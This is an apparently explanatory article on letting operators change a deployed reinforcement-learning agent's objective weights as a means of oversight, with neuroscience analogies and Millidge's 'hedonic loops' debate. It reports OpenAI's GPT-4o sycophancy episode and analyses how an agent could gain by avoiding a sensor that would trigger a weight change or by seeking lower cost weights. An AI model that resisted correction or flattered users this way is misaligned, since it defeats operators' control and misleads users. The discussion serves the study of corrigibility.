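# Changing an AI agent's objective weights during deployment as a means of oversight

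## What it means to change an agent's objective while it runs

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Many agents acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program tries actions, receives a number after each one and comes to favour the actions that lead to high totals. Designers decide what the number measures. For a delivery robot, it might count parcels delivered, with a deduction for near misses with people. The designers also decide how many parcels one near miss should outweigh. They usually decide this once, before training, and don't change it while the robot is in service.

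Designers could instead leave the objective's weights adjustable after deployment. An operator (the person or institution entitled to change a deployed agent's settings) could then make safety count for more when a corridor fills with people and for less when it empties, without stopping or retraining the robot. A setting here means any number the operator can change while the agent runs. The brain may have similar settings. Kenji Doya proposed in 2002 that chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin set global quantities of this kind. Engineers value adjustable settings mostly for convenience. Oversight places greater demands on them, because an operator may have to rely on them to correct an agent that is already doing something wrong without shutting it down.

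### Policy, reward and value

The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into actions, or into probabilities of actions. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat the policy as the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its many internal numbers, called parameters. The policy is frozen once this adjusting stops.

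Reward is the number an agent receives after each step. Value is the total reward it can expect from a given situation onwards. A good agent chooses by value, and the action with the highest value may not be the one with the highest immediate reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same book, a robot collects empty drink cans. It earns nothing for going back to its charger but loses 3 points if its battery goes flat, so when the battery is low, going back can have a higher value than searching for more cans.

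A deployed agent with a frozen policy usually does not compute a reward as it runs. Reward shaped the policy's parameters during training, and the policy then maps observations to actions without it. Editing the reward function of such an agent after training does not change its behaviour. If operators are to adjust the objective during deployment, designers have to build in a way to do so beforehand.

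### The discount factor

Most agents value a later reward less than an earlier one. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 in ten steps or a reward of 5 in two steps. The larger reward is now worth 10γ¹⁰ and the smaller 5γ². These are equal when γ⁸ is one half, or γ is about 0.917. If γ is 0.95, the agent waits for the 10 (5.99 against 4.51), but if γ is 0.90, it takes the 5 (4.05 against 3.49).

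*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) offers another interpretation of the discount factor, γ, as the agent's chance of surviving each step. With probability 1 − γ, the agent permanently enters a state that yields no reward. At γ = 0.917, that probability is 8.3% a step, so the agent has an even chance of surviving the eight extra steps, which exactly cancels the benefit of a reward twice as large. An operator who lowers the discount factor therefore makes the agent behave as though its run might end soon. Whether this is safer depends on the task, because the agent has less to gain from long-running schemes, but damage that shows up late also counts for less in its plans.

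A small change to the discount factor γ can have a large effect when γ is near 1. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.90 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ by just 0.09 can therefore make the agent's horizon ten times longer.

### The weighted objective

Dario Fumarola and Jin Tan Ruan, researchers at Amazon Web Services, built an agent with one reward, one cost and three adjustable numbers. The objective that Fumarola and Ruan, in *Mood Manifolds*, give for it can be written compactly as

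$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big( w_R\, r_t - w_C\, c_t + \tau H_t \big)\right]$$

Here r is the reward at step t and c is the cost, which in the maze game is 1 for a collision with a ghost plus a small penalty for coming near one. The reward weights, w_R and w_C, set how much the reward and cost count in the total (the number on a cost is also a reward weight, with a minus sign in front). H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and τ is the temperature, which sets how much entropy counts. 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of weighted rewards minus weighted costs, plus temperature times entropy.

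For example, a delivery robot can take a short route through a loading bay, with a reward of 10 and a hazard cost of 4, or a long route round the outside, with a reward of 8 and a hazard cost of 1. We treat each trip as a single decision, so discounting doesn't matter, and set temperature to zero for now. With a reward weight of 1 and a cost weight of w_C, the short route scores 10 − 4w_C and the long route scores 8 − w_C. The robot therefore takes the short route when w_C is below 2/3 and the long route when it is above 2/3.

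| Cost weight | Score, short route | Score, long route | Trips by short route, temperature 1 | Trips by short route, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 62% | 99% |
| 2/3 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 27% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2% | practically never |

At temperature zero, the robot's routes change all at once when the cost weight crosses a threshold. An operator who raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.6 sees no change and might well conclude that the control doesn't work, although raising it to 0.7 would reroute every trip.

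Temperature softens the switch. At a cost weight of 0.5 the two scores are 8 and 7.5, and the probability of the better route is

$$P(\text{short}) = \frac{e^{8/\tau}}{e^{8/\tau} + e^{7.5/\tau}}$$

which gives 62% at a temperature of 1 and 99% at 0.1. Only the gap between the scores matters in a formula of this type: add 1,000 to every option, as the lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) point out, and the probabilities stay the same. The randomness follows from the objective itself. At temperature 1, always taking the short route scores 8 with no entropy. Tossing a coin scores 7.75 plus 0.69 for entropy, or 8.44. The 62–38 mixture scores 7.81 plus 0.66, or 8.47, and no other mixture does better. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) states the general result: a temperature of zero brings back ordinary reward maximisation, and at any temperature above zero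 the best policy keeps some randomness.

Designers add randomness so that an agent tries unfamiliar options and can find out whether they are better. For an operator worried about hazards, neither raising nor lowering the temperature is always safer. At a cost weight of 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduces the share of trips through the loading bay from 27% to almost none. At a cost weight of 0.5, the same change raises the share from 62% to 99%. Doubling both weights has the same effect on the robot's choices as halving the temperature, unless the sum of the weights is fixed. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines linear weights as positive numbers that sum to 1. On that scale, the robot changes routes at a reward weight of 0.6 and a cost weight of 0.4.

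A weighted sum has limits that no choice of weights removes. Suppose the robot also has a middle route with a reward of 8.7 and a hazard cost of 2.5. This route is safer than the short one and earns more than the long one, so it belongs to the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Yet no cost weight makes the robot choose it. Even at a weight of 2/3, where it comes closest, it scores 7.03 and the other two score 7.33. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists this gap as a known weakness of linear weights, along with their inability to enforce a strict ranking of objectives. The second weakness matters to anyone who wants to use a cost weight as a prohibition, because at a weight of 2 the robot will still accept an extra unit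 of hazard cost for anything more than two units of reward.

### How it differs from retraining, instructing and shutting down

Retraining changes the policy's parameters. Changing an objective weight during deployment leaves the parameters unchanged and alters one of the policy's inputs. This is possible only if the designers trained a conditioned policy, which takes the objective weights as input along with its observations. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) uses such a policy for humanoid robots, with a single set of parameters for every combination of objective weights. Halfway through a game of Tetris, de las Heras Molins and colleagues shifted all the weight from dropping pieces quickly and scoring combinations to rotating pieces. After a short lag, the agent began to rotate pieces much more often, although its parameters had not changed.

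The line between a setting and an instruction is harder to draw, since both can reach a frozen network as inputs. An instruction to take the long route settles one choice. A cost weight of 1 also produces the long route, but it applies equally to every other choice the robot makes, including ones the operator never thought about, because training rewarded the policy for maximising a total in which that weight multiplied the hazard cost. This helps when the operator cannot list the situations in advance. However, raising the weight to keep the robot out of one loading bay may also make it slow down in corridors where it used to move briskly.

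Shutdown ends the run. In the formal model, it corresponds to the final state with no reward that appears when the discount factor is read as a probability of survival. Changing the weights instead leaves the agent running with all its abilities, but pursuing a different total reward. This has the advantage that the deliveries continue. The risk also continues if the new weights are wrong or the agent fails to respond to them, so an operator who can change the weights still needs an off switch.

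### What an operator could want it for

The most common reason to change an agent's weights is a new context. Fumarola and Ruan give the example of a household robot that can move quickly in an empty room but should slow down near a child. A change in prices can also be a reason. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to steer a mining cart that sells two ores and burns fuel. The weights represented the day's prices. The possible weights fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy, and when fuel is expensive enough the best policy is to collect nothing. In such cases, people's preferences have changed, though the world works as before and nobody made a mistake.

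A mistake discovered in the reward is more serious. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the changes had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. The balance between rewards was wrong, and OpenAI responded by restoring an earlier version of the whole model. The rollback began on 28 April and took 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

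If the relative weight of the two signals had been adjustable during deployment, OpenAI could in principle have turned one down and kept the rest of the update. This would have helped because the neglected signal already existed, but reweighting cannot add an objective that the designers left out. If the delivery robot's training included no penalty for noise, the operator has no weight to raise when the neighbours complain, and only retraining the robot or restricting where it goes will help.

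The last use is to make an agent more cautious after an alarm. Whenever an alarm score crossed a threshold, Fumarola and Ruan's controller cut the reward weight from 2 to 1 and raised the cost weight from 0.25 to 2, over ten steps. In their maze game, the chance of a collision after the alarm fell from 6.1% to 1.7%. The same change would make the delivery robot take the long route instead of the short one. However, the alarm was based on the agent's own learned estimate of future cost, so it could protect only against hazards that the estimate had detected.

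### Four tests

Four tests separate a setting that gives an operator oversight from one that is merely handy, or that does nothing.

1. The agent responds to the setting. Fumarola and Ruan define a minimum: with the parameters frozen, there must be at least one observation for which two values of the settings produce different action probabilities. An agent whose designers used the weights only in training fails outright, because a computation cannot depend on a number it never reads. The minimum is very low, since a difference in a single situation satisfies it. de las Heras Molins and colleagues ask for more, namely that different weights lead to measurably different results.

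2. The response is predictable. More weight on an objective should bring more of that objective, by an amount the operator can roughly foresee. Hayes and colleagues warn against assuming proportion: an engineer who wants twice the output from a power station cannot get it just by doubling the reward for output. The direction can be wrong as well. In one of the games that de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested, raising the weight on an objective tended to lower the agent's score on it.

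3. The agent does not work for or against the change. Response and predictability are enough for tuning, where nothing resists the operator's hand. Oversight has to hold when the agent's plans and the operator's wishes have come apart. The standard theory assumes the difficulty away: *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent, beyond its power to change at will. A deployed agent may have some influence over its settings all the same, if only through what its operator gets to see. Take the delivery robot at a cost weight of 0.5, with a score of 8 in prospect. If the operator raises the weight to 1, the robot will take the long route, which is worth 7.5 by the weights now in force. A robot that plans by its present weights thus has half a point to gain from preventing the change, perhaps by staying out of range of the sensor that would trigger it.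 A robot that scores the future by whatever weights will then apply has an incentive to seek a change, since a cost weight of zero would lift the same short trip from 8 to 10. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent changes made through the designated channel. The test here also rules out angling for them.

4. The operator knows in time which way to move the setting. This is a test of people and instruments as much as of the agent, and it is easy to underrate. Tuning as few as four reward weights is surprisingly hard even in problems small enough to tabulate, according to earlier work that *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites. Separate objectives help with diagnosis. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot smashed a vase. An agent with one combined score can report only that swerving would have been worth 3.451 less. An agent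 that keeps its objectives apart can report that swerving would have saved the vase and raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and a person can then judge whether the weights were at fault or the estimate was. Information also has to reach someone who will act on it. In the sycophancy case, as Futurism tells it, OpenAI had reports from expert testers about the model's behaviour and disregarded them. And some situations leave very little time. Before deployment, Fumarola and Ruan mark the combinations of settings at which cost rises faster than the monitor can react, and an operator with a slower monitor would have to rule out more of them.

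## What brains show about changing goals from outside

Animals change what they pursue many times a day without relearning how to get it. A hungry rat works for food, then ignores it once full. Hormones that track the body's needs cause much of this change, together with neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which alter how large circuits work without rewiring them. Brains therefore offer some evidence on whether adjusting a trained system from outside can redirect it, and on what else the adjustment disturbs.

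### Doya's proposal

Doya, a computational neuroscientist, matched four neuromodulators to four quantities in a standard learning program. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the value of taking action a in situation s. It corrects the estimate after each step and chooses its actions by it:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta \qquad\quad P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

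Doya assigned dopamine to the reward-prediction error δ, which is how much better or worse an outcome is than the animal expected. He assigned serotonin to the discount factor γ, acetylcholine to the learning rate α, and noradrenaline to the inverse temperature β. If a rat expects a reward of 5 from pressing a lever, gets 8, and expects no later reward, δ is 3. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the rat's estimate to 5.3, and a rate of 0.5 moves it to 6.5.

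Only the discount factor and the temperature on Doya's list are settings an operator could change in an agent with a frozen policy. The prediction error is a signal that differs at every step, and the learning rate has no effect once learning has stopped. The list also contains nothing like a reward weight, and changing an animal's patience or tendency to explore would not by itself make it prefer salt to sugar.

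### What later experiments found

*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana et al., 2024) reports that the link between dopamine and prediction error has the best support. Dopamine neurons become more active when a reward is larger than predicted, stay at their baseline when it matches the prediction, and become less active when it is smaller. Even this link now looks more complicated, because dopamine neurons differ from one another and also play a part in movement and motivation.

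The case for serotonin as a discount factor is weaker. Miyazaki and colleagues (2018), in *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin neurons on patience*, used light to activate serotonin neurons in mice waiting for food. The stimulation made the mice wait longer on trials without food when food came on 75% of trials, but not when it came on 50% or 25%. A higher discount factor should make waiting more attractive at all three odds. Perhaps serotonin acts more on the animal's confidence that the food is coming.

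Patience is linked to dopamine as well as serotonin. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that both chemicals raised the value people placed on rewards that required time or effort. Doya gave acetylcholine the role of setting the learning rate, but *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* (2018) reports that serotonergic stimulation changed how fast animals learned, an effect visible after long gaps between trials. Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019), in *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, changed people's learning rates with methylphenidate, a drug that raises dopamine and noradrenaline.

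Noradrenaline does seem to affect exploration. Tervo and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral variability through stochastic choice and its gating by anterior cingulate cortex*, had rats play a guessing game against computer opponents. The rats tried to outwit opponents they could beat, but when they faced one they could not beat, they switched to choosing more or less at random and ignored the results of earlier choices. The researchers could control this switch by manipulating the noradrenaline-releasing fibres that reach one region of the frontal cortex.

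The direction of the effect is less settled. Doya argued from brief bursts of noradrenaline, which accompany focused choice, so in his mapping more noradrenaline means a lower temperature. Lee and colleagues argued from the steady background level, which is high in distractible, exploring animals, and made the opposite assignment. Their agent consists of several copies trained side by side. It measures how much the copies disagree, ℰ, and how variable the payoffs themselves are, 𝒜, and then sets

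$$\alpha = \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{E} + \mathcal{A}}, \qquad \tau = \text{average of } \mathcal{E} \text{ over the actions}$$

If ℰ is 3 for every action and 𝒜 is 1, the learning rate is 0.75 and the temperature is 3. If the copies start to agree and ℰ falls to 0.5, the learning rate drops to 0.33 and the temperature to 0.5. Lee and colleagues tested the agent on slot machines whose odds changed without warning and concluded that the adjustments helped, although results varied widely. They left out serotonin because they found no agreed explanation of what drives its level. The agent sets its learning rate and temperature from its own uncertainty, with no operator involved, so the work is relevant to tuning but has little bearing on oversight.

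### One chemical, different circuits

One problem with Doya's mapping is that a neuromodulator has no single effect. The review *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* (2017) gives the example of acetylcholine, which increases attention by acting in the sensory cortex and decreases it by acting in the cingulate cortex and the hippocampus. Dopamine's effect depends on which of two receptor types it reaches.

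The effect also depends on what the circuit is already doing. In *Neuromodulation of Neuronal Circuits* (2012), the neurobiologist Eve Marder reviews her work on the roughly 30 neurons that drive the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The peptide proctolin greatly speeds up a slow stomach rhythm but has little effect on one that is already fast. Similarly, *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* (2025) found that methamphetamine's effect on people's learning varied with how well they did without it.

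Another of Marder's results complicates the testing of settings. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the stomach circuit. Several hundred thousand produced a realistic rhythm, even though their internal strengths differed widely. Circuits that behave alike may therefore differ in ways that show only when a modulator arrives. The same could be true of two delivery robots that drive identically at a cost weight of 0.5. If their networks differ, good behaviour by one at a weight of 2 is weak evidence about the other. For the same reason, an operator should repeat the tests after every retraining.

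### Dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease

Doctors have deliberately adjusted the neuromodulator dopamine since the 1960s. Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, and patients find it increasingly hard to move. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, restores much of the lost movement, as do dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors.

Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, examined 3,090 treated patients and found that 13.6% had at least one of these four problems. The figure was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and 6.9% among the rest. A survey at one point in time cannot prove that the agonists caused the difference, but the compulsions commonly fade after doctors reduce the dose.

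One widely held explanation is that the disease depletes dopamine earlier and more severely in the regions that control movement than in those that deal with reward, so a dose that is right for the movement regions can be too high for the reward regions. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), Berridge and Robinson distinguish how strongly a reward attracts someone from how much they enjoy it, and tie dopamine only to the attraction. On this view, a patient may gamble more without enjoying it more.

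The drug worked as labeled, but it harmed the patients through gambling and damage to their finances. Anyone who monitored only their gait would have missed this. A test of a robot's speed setting therefore has to measure things that the setting is not supposed to affect.

Lowering the dose again does not always restore the earlier state either. Rabinak and Nirenberg (2010), in *Dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome in Parkinson disease*, followed 26 patients whose doctors had reduced their agonist dose. Five developed a withdrawal syndrome with symptoms such as anxiety, depression and craving, and all five already had a compulsion of the kind Weintraub and colleagues counted. In a frozen artificial policy, by contrast, restoring the old weights restores the old mapping exactly, though it doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime.

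### The salt experiment

Bodily needs are a closer analogue to a reward weight. Water becomes more rewarding to a thirsty animal and warmth to a cold one, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that even seawater tastes good to an animal short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this effect of sodium deficiency to test whether a need can redirect learned behaviour immediately.

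Researchers trained twelve rats that had never lacked salt. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats shrank from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

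One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any salt. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pushed it down over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so they cannot have learned that it was now pleasant. They did not approach the sugar lever more than before, and they still almost never approached the lever that predicted nothing. Once their sodium was back to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, again before they had retasted the strong solution.

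So the change was fast, specific and at least partly reversible, which is what an operator would want from a setting. But a single positive weight could not have produced it. If the learned value of the salt lever is −2, multiplying it by any positive number leaves it negative. Zhang and colleagues' *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) avoids this problem by adding a term. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the learned value r becomes r + log κ, where κ depends on the bodily state and equals 1 when nothing has changed. At κ = 20 the lever's value rises from −2 to about +1. This describes the reversal well enough but does not explain why κ should rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever.

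Separate predictions of disgust and sodium would explain the rat's behavior. Suppose the rat had learned that the lever brings 3 units of disgust and 1 unit of sodium. With a weight of 1 on each, the lever's total value is 1 − 3 = −2. Raising the weight on sodium to 5 changes the total to 5 − 3 = +2. The sugar lever's value doesn't change, because that lever brings no sodium. The delivery robot's weights work the same way, because its designers kept reward and hazard cost separate.

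### When animals fail to switch

Rats in a fairly similar experiment did not adjust. The neuroscience researcher Steven Byrnes compares the two experiments in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had earlier drunk sugar water while thirsty.

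Byrnes suspects that delay matters. The salt arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In related work by Balleine, rats that had learned while hungry kept pressing a food lever when they were full, but did not then open the flap. The change in hunger had affected the last step of the routine but not the first. Long practice can also keep an action going after its result has lost all value. A delivery robot with the same flaw would still set out for the loading bay after its cost weight went up, then stop at the entrance.

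Byrnes also points out that the rats in the salt experiment may have generalised from mild experience, since they had probably been slightly short of salt now and then and their ordinary feed tasted faintly salty. He thinks this is less likely than an inborn rule, but the experiment does not rule it out.

It is also unclear where in the brain the switch happens. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) fed rats to satiety and found that a food cue immediately triggered less dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation, without any new pairing of cue and food. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the same region did not change animals' appetite for salt.

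### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge applies such cases to AI safety in a blog post, *Hedonic loops taming RL* (2023), arguing that hunger and satiety prove that a controllable kind of learning agent exists. His claim is stronger than the one in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), which says that bodily regulation had already inspired researchers to build agents that switch goals.

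He starts by observing that a small control loop in the hypothalamus, which monitors the body's energy supply, several times a day changes the value an animal places on food. The animal's behaviour changes immediately. This is puzzling because, in the standard account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn a model-free policy, which maps situations straight to actions without predicting their consequences. Such a policy, like a robot's frozen one, should not respond to a changed reward function until the animal retrains it.

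Millidge argues that planning with a world model in the cortex can't fully explain how animals adjust to changing needs. Needs change so constantly that, if planning did all the adjusting, the model-free system would spend its time pursuing outdated goals, and evolution would probably not have kept a system that uses so much energy. Insects also have hunger and satiety, but no cortex. He infers that some simple and very old model-free algorithm lets an outer loop reweight objectives without retraining. If evolution found such an algorithm, engineers can too, and they could give an operator the control that the hypothalamus has in animals. The operator could then correct a badly specified reward during deployment, or limit how hard the agent pursues any one goal.

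Millidge's own candidate model learns a separate value estimate for each kind of reward and adds the estimates together using adjustable weights. *Reward Bases* (2024), a later paper on this model, shows that, unlike the standard learning rule, it reproduces the immediate changes in rats' dopamine activity and behaviour after a change in bodily state. Millidge calls the evidence for large networks speculative.

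### The replies

Millidge copied the post to the forum LessWrong as *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, and several readers disputed the biology. One asked why ordinary learning would not be enough, since an animal could sense its hunger as it senses anything else and learn what to do when hungry. Millidge agreed that this happens but cited the salt experiment (under the name "Morrison and Berridge") as proof that such learning cannot explain everything, because the rats had never been short of salt before. A commenter replied that the salt result comes from the brain's planning system, which lets the rat imagine the taste and how it would feel. Millidge thought a flexible model-free system was more likely, because the response is so basic.

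Robinson and Berridge's position falls between the two. They write that the switch requires only a minimal kind of model-based information. The rat needs to remember that the lever signals saltiness, but it doesn't need a memory of saltiness having been good. This weakens Millidge's use of the experiment, because an agent that predicts what it will encounter and separately looks up how much that is currently worth could pass the salt test without the algorithm he has in mind. The insects he cites may be better evidence, though only if they don't make such predictions. On both accounts, a change in the agent's needs can redirect learned behaviour without retraining, but the accounts differ over what an engineer would have to build.

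Another objection concerned Millidge's hope that designers could combine policies in proportion to the weights on their objectives. A commenter pointed out that a driver at a junction may have good reasons to turn left and good reasons to turn right, but averaging the two would cause a crash. He suggested that a brain might pick one drive's plan at random and carry it through, and another reader added that the basal ganglia are thought to let one plan through while suppressing the others. The objection is sound against averaging actions, but it doesn't apply to a system that adds up the values of each complete option and then picks one, as the delivery robot does with its routes and Millidge's candidate does with its separate estimates.

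### Whether the animal goes along with it

The most important objection for oversight came from a commenter who had published models of how brains balance several goals. He agreed that goals can be switchable in this way but saw little safety benefit. He argued that being able to give an agent a new goal is useful only while the operator controls the agent. Once the agent acts independently, he said, it will do whatever it wants, and making its wants more complex won't protect anyone. Millidge replied that mammals obey their bodily needs with remarkable consistency, and that crude loops in the hypothalamus keep a far more complex cortex under control.

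Millidge had also described these loops as almost entirely corrigible, since people seldom fight them, but he gave two exceptions. People with bulimia eat and then vomit, which relieves hunger while avoiding the calories. He also expects that many people would remove the mechanism that makes pleasure fade if they could edit their own brains. In both cases the person understands the loop well enough to get around it. Most animals cannot reach their hypothalamus, so they may obey these loops more because they can't change them than because they don't want to.

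Parkinson's patients can adjust their own dopamine medication because they hold the pills. *Hedonistic homeostatic dysregulation in patients with Parkinson's disease on dopamine replacement therapies* (Giovannoni et al., 2000) describes 15 patients who kept raising their doses well beyond what their movement required, even though the excess caused severe involuntary movements. The drug had changed what they wanted, including how much of the drug they wanted. An artificial agent that could influence its own objective weights might drift in the same way.

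The rats had no warning of the injection and no way to avoid it. Their behaviour shows that a trained animal can respond to a changed need quickly and in a predictable direction, but not what it would do if it foresaw the change and could prevent it. People foresee their own hunger and mostly cooperate with it. For example, someone who has just eaten still buys food for tomorrow. But hunger benefits the person who feels it, and ignoring it for long enough is fatal. An operator who raises a robot's cost weight does so to benefit the people in the corridor, and the change may be purely a loss when judged by the robot's current weights.

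## Building a policy that responds to new settings

The rats in the salt experiment already had a mechanism that let their bodily state change their behaviour, but a trained network needs its designers to build in a way for new objective weights to affect what it does. If the delivery robot's frozen policy takes only camera images as input, changing the cost weight in a configuration file won't change how the robot behaves.

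It is easy to overlook that a trained network can respond to new settings only if it takes them as input. *Mood Manifolds* exists in two undated manuscripts. In what appears to be the earlier one, Fumarola and Ruan scaled a game-playing agent's learning signals by three numbers and wrote that an operator could switch its behaviour by rewriting those numbers in memory. But the network did not take the numbers as input, and they had trained new networks from scratch for each of 36 combinations, so they had not tested one agent at different settings. The other manuscript uses a network without this input as a control. When Fumarola and Ruan varied the settings on a single frozen copy, the results stayed in one small cluster.

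Temperature is a partial exception. An operator with access to a frozen network's action scores can divide them by a new temperature before they become probabilities. This makes the agent's choices more or less random but doesn't change which action scores highest. To change that, designers can train one network on many settings, learn a separate value for each reward, or keep a library of policies.

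### One network, many weights

The most direct method is to feed the reward weights into the network and vary them during training. Abels and colleagues built a network for their mining cart that processes the camera image first and takes in the weights at a later layer. For each action, the network estimates how much of each ore the cart will sell and how much fuel it will burn. The agent multiplies each estimate by its weight, adds the results and takes the action with the highest sum.

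Their agent kept learning while prices changed, so it risked forgetting what to do at earlier prices. To prevent this, Abels and colleagues trained the network on each stored experience at two sets of weights, the current set $w_t$ and a set $w_j$ drawn at random from those it had met before:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|y_{w_t} - Q(s,a;w_t)\big| + \big|y_{w_j} - Q(s,a;w_j)\big|\Big)$$

Here Q is the network's current estimate and y is the target, which is the rewards just received plus the discounted value of the next situation under those weights. Training on both sets of weights also pushes the network to distinguish between them, because the same experience can have a different value under each.

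An ordinary store of past experience discards the oldest first, so after a long period of expensive fuel, when the agent rarely digs, it would hold little experience of digging. Abels and colleagues added a second store that accepts an old episode only if it makes the collection more varied, as measured by the episode's total on each objective. They kept episodes whole because the cart is rewarded for ore only when it sells the ore at the base, and a missing step would break the link between digging and that reward.

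Designers who plan to freeze the policy can do all this before deployment. If the robot stores reward and cost separately, it can use the same trip to learn about any weight. For example, a trip with a reward of 10 and a hazard cost of 4 scores 8 at a cost weight of 0.5 and 2 at a cost weight of 2. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) use this method in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent collects all its experience under one standard reward, and half of its training updates rescore that experience under alternative rewards. Changing only the network's input then altered a simulated cheetah's running speed, a hopping robot's height and a humanoid's effort about as well as in an agent that had practised under every reward. When they recomputed the rewards but did not tell the network which reward applied, performance fell by up to 40%.

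This is attractive for safety because the robot can learn the value of reckless behaviour without having to practise it. However, Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to learn behaviour that the standard policy rarely produces. A robot that has practised only at a low cost weight has seldom waited for a pedestrian, so it has very little experience to draw on when an operator needs to set a high cost weight in an emergency.

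Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues at Sony also varied the weights during training in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026). Their agent for the combat game Horizon Forbidden West had a fixed task reward and 18 adjustable weights for fighting styles, such as using traps or a particular weapon. Drawing all 18 weights independently mostly produced incompatible demands and a clearly worse agent. Activating one style at a time worked better, and it worked best when the active weight varied over its whole range, even though the tests used only one value per style. Recomputing each experience at four additional sets of weights also helped substantially.

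The resulting agent could combine styles that it had almost never encountered together. Capobianco and colleagues tested 16 compatible pairs of a weapon or trap with a type of ammunition. The requested weapon did the most damage in 15 pairs, and the requested ammunition did in 12. They also trained a racing agent with a weight on tyre wear. At the highest weight, cars could go up to 60% longer before a pit stop but were two to three seconds slower per lap. With a negative weight, the agent deliberately slid the cars through corners.

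### Adding up separate values

Designers can instead have the agent learn how much of each reward a policy will collect and apply the weights afterwards. Let $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of reward i if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows policy π from then on. For any weights w, the value of the action is

$$Q_w^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

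The middle step holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the weights are constants that can move outside the average. The result is exact for any weights, provided the policy stays the same. Millidge's reward bases use this identity.

But the best policy usually changes with the weights. Suppose the road to the loading bay now passes a side gate where the robot can leave the road.

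| Plan | Reward | Hazard cost | Score at cost weight 0.5 | Score at cost weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay road, then through the bay | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Bay road, then the side gate | 8.4 | 1 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Long route | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 7 |

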